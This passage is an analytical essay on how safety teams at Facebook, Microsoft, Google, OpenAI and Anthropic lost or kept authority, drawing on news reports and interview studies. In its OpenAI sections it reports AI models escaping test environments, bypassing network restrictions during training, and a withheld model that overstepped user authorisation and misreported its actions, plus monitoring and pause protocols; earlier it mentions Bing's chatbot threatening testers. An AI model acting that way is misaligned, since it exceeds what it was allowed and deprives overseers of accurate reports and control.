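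On 2 December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook dispersed its civic integrity team among other groups. Guy Rosen, the vice-president for integrity, said the company was moving the team into a larger central one to apply methods developed for elections to other problems, such as false health claims. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, concluded that Facebook thought the danger had passed. She later gave thousands of internal documents to journalists and the US securities regulator. Facebook replied that it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent $13 billion on them since 2016.

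Those figures describe responsibility, and Haugen's complaint was about authority, so both could be right. Rioters stormed the US Capitol five weeks after Facebook dispersed the team, and some had organised on Facebook, but nobody can show that an intact team would have prevented the attack. Public pressure probably best explains the timing. Facebook had expanded its election work after an outcry over the 2016 presidential election, and it broke up the team once the next one was over.

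### Persuading without authority

Facebook was unusual in how much leaked, but interviews suggest that its safety staff were in a common position. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations who worked on making AI fair or otherwise responsible. Most described their work as reactive, with companies acting after bad press or when a regulator took an interest. The companies often relied on volunteers who did the ethics work on top of their ordinary jobs. Performance reviews gave them little credit for it, and the companies' measures of success did not count prevented harms.

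Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023). The paper calls these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to persuade product teams that were free to ignore them. Three things made this harder. Teams organised their work around launches, so they did not welcome concerns that might cause delay. Managers wanted numbers, but ethical harms can rarely be quantified. Companies also reorganised so often that an ethics worker who had won a product manager's trust might have to start again with somebody else. Ethics workers personally bore the risk of annoying colleagues, and that risk was greatest for those from groups that already had less standing in the company.

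Neither study interviewed a balanced sample, and ethics staff may blame product managers for rejecting ideas that were simply poor. Still, the findings fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which people neglect whatever their employer cannot measure. They also suggest that reorganisation can destroy knowledge about colleagues that doesn't appear on an organisation chart. At the battery company, for example, the head of safety may have spent two years learning which bike engineers will admit to a doubt. If the company moves the head of safety to another division, most of that knowledge is lost, even if the job description stays the same.

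### Microsoft and Google in 2023

As AI was becoming a mass-market product, Microsoft closed a team that worked with its product designers to apply the company's AI principles. The newsletter Platformer reported in 2023 that Microsoft had cut this ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in October 2022, then closed it the following March. In a recording of the meeting about the first cut, obtained by Platformer, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, and said it was investing more in responsible AI work overall.

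Microsoft put a chatbot based on one of those models into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks. Within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening some testers, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

Google was trying to catch up with competitors when it released its chatbot Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for applying Google's AI principles, had overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready for release. Bloomberg also reported that she had told staff a product might be good enough to launch with a fairness score of 80% or 85%. Gennai disputed part of this. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the team's assessment, added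 risks it had missed, and then passed it to senior leaders in research, product and business, who approved a limited experimental launch.

If Bloomberg is right, the overruling happened inside the safety office, before any executive outside it had to take responsibility, so a log of vetoes would not have recorded it. Competition best explains both companies' conduct, since both already had safety offices and written principles but lowered their standards when a rival's product put pressure on them to move faster.

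### The board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger arrangement on paper. In October 2023 OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that approved decisions by either company to release models above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model above that level.

According to Madhyamam Online, which summarises a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance, although OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leaders at the time, so it is unclear how much Altman could have reported. In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that its Indian tests had used "earlier models". It later denied to The New York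 Times that the tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had.

The joint board relied on Microsoft to bring its own plans forward, and nothing stopped the test when Microsoft didn't. A joint board should be harder to ignore than an internal one, because each company has a partner watching, but Microsoft's hurry to challenge Google in search gave it a reason to exploit this weakness. Nobody seems to have faced consequences. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". In Bovens's terms, the two companies had a forum that could pass judgement but did not do so.

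IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports an allegation that in late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that the panel had approved one of three features.

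Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn testimony in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Sam Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. Musk's lawyer contended that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reports, but Murati's testimony was about what Altman had told her, not whether a review took place. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports. The verdict was on Musk's claims against the company and does not settle whether any particular model skipped its review.

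Toner's request for documents is the most useful detail here because it took little effort and replaced the chief executive's summary with the record itself. Directors who rely on the chief executive for information have only what Aghion and Tirole called formal authority.

Even a well-informed board can lose a dispute with a chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many investors objected, and he returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and one other director who had voted to remove him gave up their seats. The board's power to hire and fire the chief executive was the clearest in the company, but the board could use it only as long as employees and investors accepted the result.

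### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team until both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved the remaining staff into other research groups. Leike complained that safety had come second to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). People familiar with the team later said it had never received the promised computing power. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

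OpenAI had given this team's leaders a goal, public backing and a budget, but product and research groups wanted the same chips, and the company's leaders decided who got them. They made those decisions while trying to stay ahead of Google and Anthropic, so it is hard to say how a more safety-minded leader facing the same competition would have chosen.

Outsiders learned of such disputes only because people who left were willing to talk, but OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity. In May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he had not known about it (Fortune, 2024). Public pressure led OpenAI to drop the clause, which no internal safeguard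 had done.

The release of GPT-4o that same month shows the time pressure on safety testers. Employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed the safety evaluation into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. An OpenAI representative, quoted in the Sun Journal's reprint, said the team had foreseen the short schedule, spoken to company leaders in April, and agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. The representative said the team had also rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in several cities so that testing could begin as soon as the model was ready.

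The fallback plan was sensible, because a company can reject a model more easily if it has something else to launch that day. NASA, for example, had a spare spacecraft when it refused to use Starliner. But a fallback doesn't help with dangers that take longer than a week to find.

### Safety moves under research

OpenAI reorganised repeatedly. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. It closed a small team concerned with its mission in February 2026, and in July 2026 it merged the leadership of safety and research. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems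 since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would take over temporarily. Stan describes this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen's reason was that he wanted safety work to be part of developing the most advanced models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

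The argument for the merger is serious, because a safety team that works with the researchers can change how they train a model, while one that first sees it a week before launch can do little except object. The Columbia board and the Nimrod review both criticised safety staff who were too far from the technical work. But the Columbia board also wanted safety staff to be independent of the programme, and OpenAI has made them less independent. Jain now reports to someone who is also responsible for research and who reports to Chen. The merger therefore probably makes safety staff better informed but also makes it riskier for them to say no.

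### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different owners for biological risk and cyberattacks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) says the company described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public, and adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

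An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, saying that the company had not disbanded the team and had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The newspaper did not withdraw the report. As Constantin points out, both sides agree that each subject has its own leader, so they disagree mostly about whether the result still counts as a team.

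The more important question is who looks at all the subjects together. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI's statement implies that Jain does. Dividing the work by subject makes a named specialist accountable for each danger, but nobody may be responsible for the connections between subjects, as with General Motors's ignition switch. A model that is skilled at both computer intrusion and AI research might be more dangerous than either specialist's assessment suggests. OpenAI's structure alone doesn't show whether it has covered that gap, because that depends on how much time Jain has to compare the assessments.

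Commercial pressure explains the change if OpenAI made it to streamline for investors. If OpenAI's account is right, the change was an ordinary restructuring that kept a single head of safety. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### The pauses and the withheld model

Despite these changes, OpenAI's decisions over the next two months suggest that safety still had influence at the company.

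In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) connects the incident with the two-week pause in some training that OpenAI announced on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI said that the new security work had caused great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

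According to the same announcement, the monitoring system should page the safety, security and research teams after a top-priority alert. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions again. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

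If this was a top-priority alert, the delay was five times the limit that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. As in the Chevron fire, though on a smaller scale, several teams could have halted the run, and each had enough doubt to wait. Nine days later, OpenAI published a rule that pauses a run if nobody acknowledges an alert, but it would not have paused this one, because somebody had acknowledged the alert. One named person on duty should have had to either stop the run or sign for letting it continue.

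OpenAI then took stronger action, permanently abandoning the affected run and pausing all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had also set AI agents to attack the few services that still had limited internet access, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

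On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain's explanation that the model fell short both in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done. Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so withholding it also meant giving up an improvement. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had paused.

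The public record contains more about who explained these decisions than about who made them.

| Decision in 2026 | Who explained it | Who made it, as far as OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams move under research, July | Mark Chen | Chen announced it to staff |
| Catastrophic-risk work divided by subject, July | A spokesperson | No individual named |
| Two-week training pause, announced in August | The company | No individual named |
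| Stopping the affected run, 20 September | The company | Staff, by hand |
| Wider training pause, September | The company | No individual named |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Saachi Jain | No individual named, though Altman defended it |

Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release. Jain, the head of safety, may have recommended withholding Astra and got Altman's agreement at once, or may have had to win a long argument. Only the second case would show that the head of safety can stop a release that other executives want.

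### Why OpenAI stopped

The new structure may explain the Astra decision, which came about eleven weeks after the merger. Concerns from testing reached the decision-makers before the launch, as Chen had said they would. The decision at least counts against the prediction that a head of safety under a research executive would never get a model stopped. But one decision is weak evidence, and OpenAI might have done the same under the old structure.

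OpenAI also lost less by stopping than it seemed to. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old and still on sale. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* notes that OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. The company hoped to train later models from the same base, so it did not lose all the work. A model that misreports what it has done is also a bad product, and Altman told CNBC that withholding it was part of the normal course of business. Safety and sales mostly favoured the same decision, so this was an easier test than the head of bikes would face over the charging software.

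OpenAI held back despite competitive pressure to release. thezvi thought this decision left Anthropic, whose Opus 5.5 was already on sale, in a strong position. A rival's lead therefore doesn't always push a company into releasing.

OpenAI was under exceptionally high public pressure when it withheld Astra, so a bad launch would have done it serious harm. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone within the decade. The Business Times' *‘Ill-advised moment’: OpenAI’s Altman rules out 2026 IPO amid AI safety fears* (2026) reports that three days later Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, all called for slower development. Altman also put off OpenAI's share listing until at least 2027. On the day OpenAI withheld Astra, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT.

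Pressure and leadership together seem the best explanation, because leaders still had to choose how to respond and could have only added new safeguards, without a pause. The decisions may therefore not show what OpenAI would do in a year with less pressure. Jasper Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, published in the newsletter Transformer, but argues that no private company should decide whether its own dangerous product reaches the public.

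### Robinson's criticism

Five days after OpenAI withheld Astra, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned because the company's culture was broken. In three and a half years there, he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework.

Robinson mainly criticised the practice of releasing a system, finding the problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his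 complaint that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He believed that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, but he did not think that rules and laws alone would solve the problem.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to. He also said it was strengthening the security of its research, improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators.

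The reply is accurate about the pauses, but the pauses partly support Robinson's account. OpenAI paused training in August after one security failure and in September after another, which is the cycle he described. Withholding Astra fits his account less well, because testers found the fault before any customer did. Robinson's view is close to Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster. He is a former employee who acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, so he is not a neutral witness, but he also gave up an influential job to say this.

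Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, which reported Robinson's departure, did not connect it with the dismissals. Companies have to protect secrets, and the researchers may have done what OpenAI alleges. But their former colleagues will have noticed that all three worked on safety, and some may now be slower to write down a concern.

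Commercial pressure has also led people outside the safety teams to leave. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February when OpenAI introduced advertising to ChatGPT. She compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and doubted that the company would keep its promises about how advertisements would work.

### Anthropic's pledge and its risk report

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. By the company's own account, it had a version of its Claude chatbot ready in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but did not release it for fear of starting a race. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in a market that OpenAI then dominated. The company had no formal safety policy at the time, so the decision must have come from its leaders.

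Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy a year later, and in February 2026 it removed the policy's unilateral commitment to pause. Under the version then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan, the officer since 2024, defended the change in an interview with TIME. He was therefore responsible both for upholding the commitment and, with the chief executive, for proposing its removal.

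As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had never stopped a training run because of the commitment. Its leaders dropped the commitment when it looked likely to constrain them, which is a poor sign for any promise a company makes to itself. They cited competition, which was probably the main reason. But OpenAI faced the same rivals when it paused seven months later. Competition made the commitment harder to keep, and Anthropic's leaders decided it was not worth keeping. Having an officer, a board and a trust did not prevent the change, though it did mean that people outside management had to approve it.

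Earlier that month Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, had resigned. In a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say which decisions he meant, so the letter is weak evidence about the policy, but it resembles what Leike and Robinson said about OpenAI.

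Without that commitment, more depends on Anthropic's risk reports. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the August 2026 report and concluded in November that it understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. In a separate assessment using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

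This matters for safety because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to test each advance. METR's finding does not show that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. The company was preparing to sell shares, and its financial interest could have favoured reporting either faster or slower progress. Investors might have welcomed news of faster progress, while regulators might have found it alarming. The report may simply have relied on figures that went out of date within weeks.

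The correction counts in favour of Anthropic's arrangements. Exame's *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (2026) reports that Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Outsiders with such access can catch mistakes that visitors to formal meetings would miss. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion but cannot check most of the evidence behind it.
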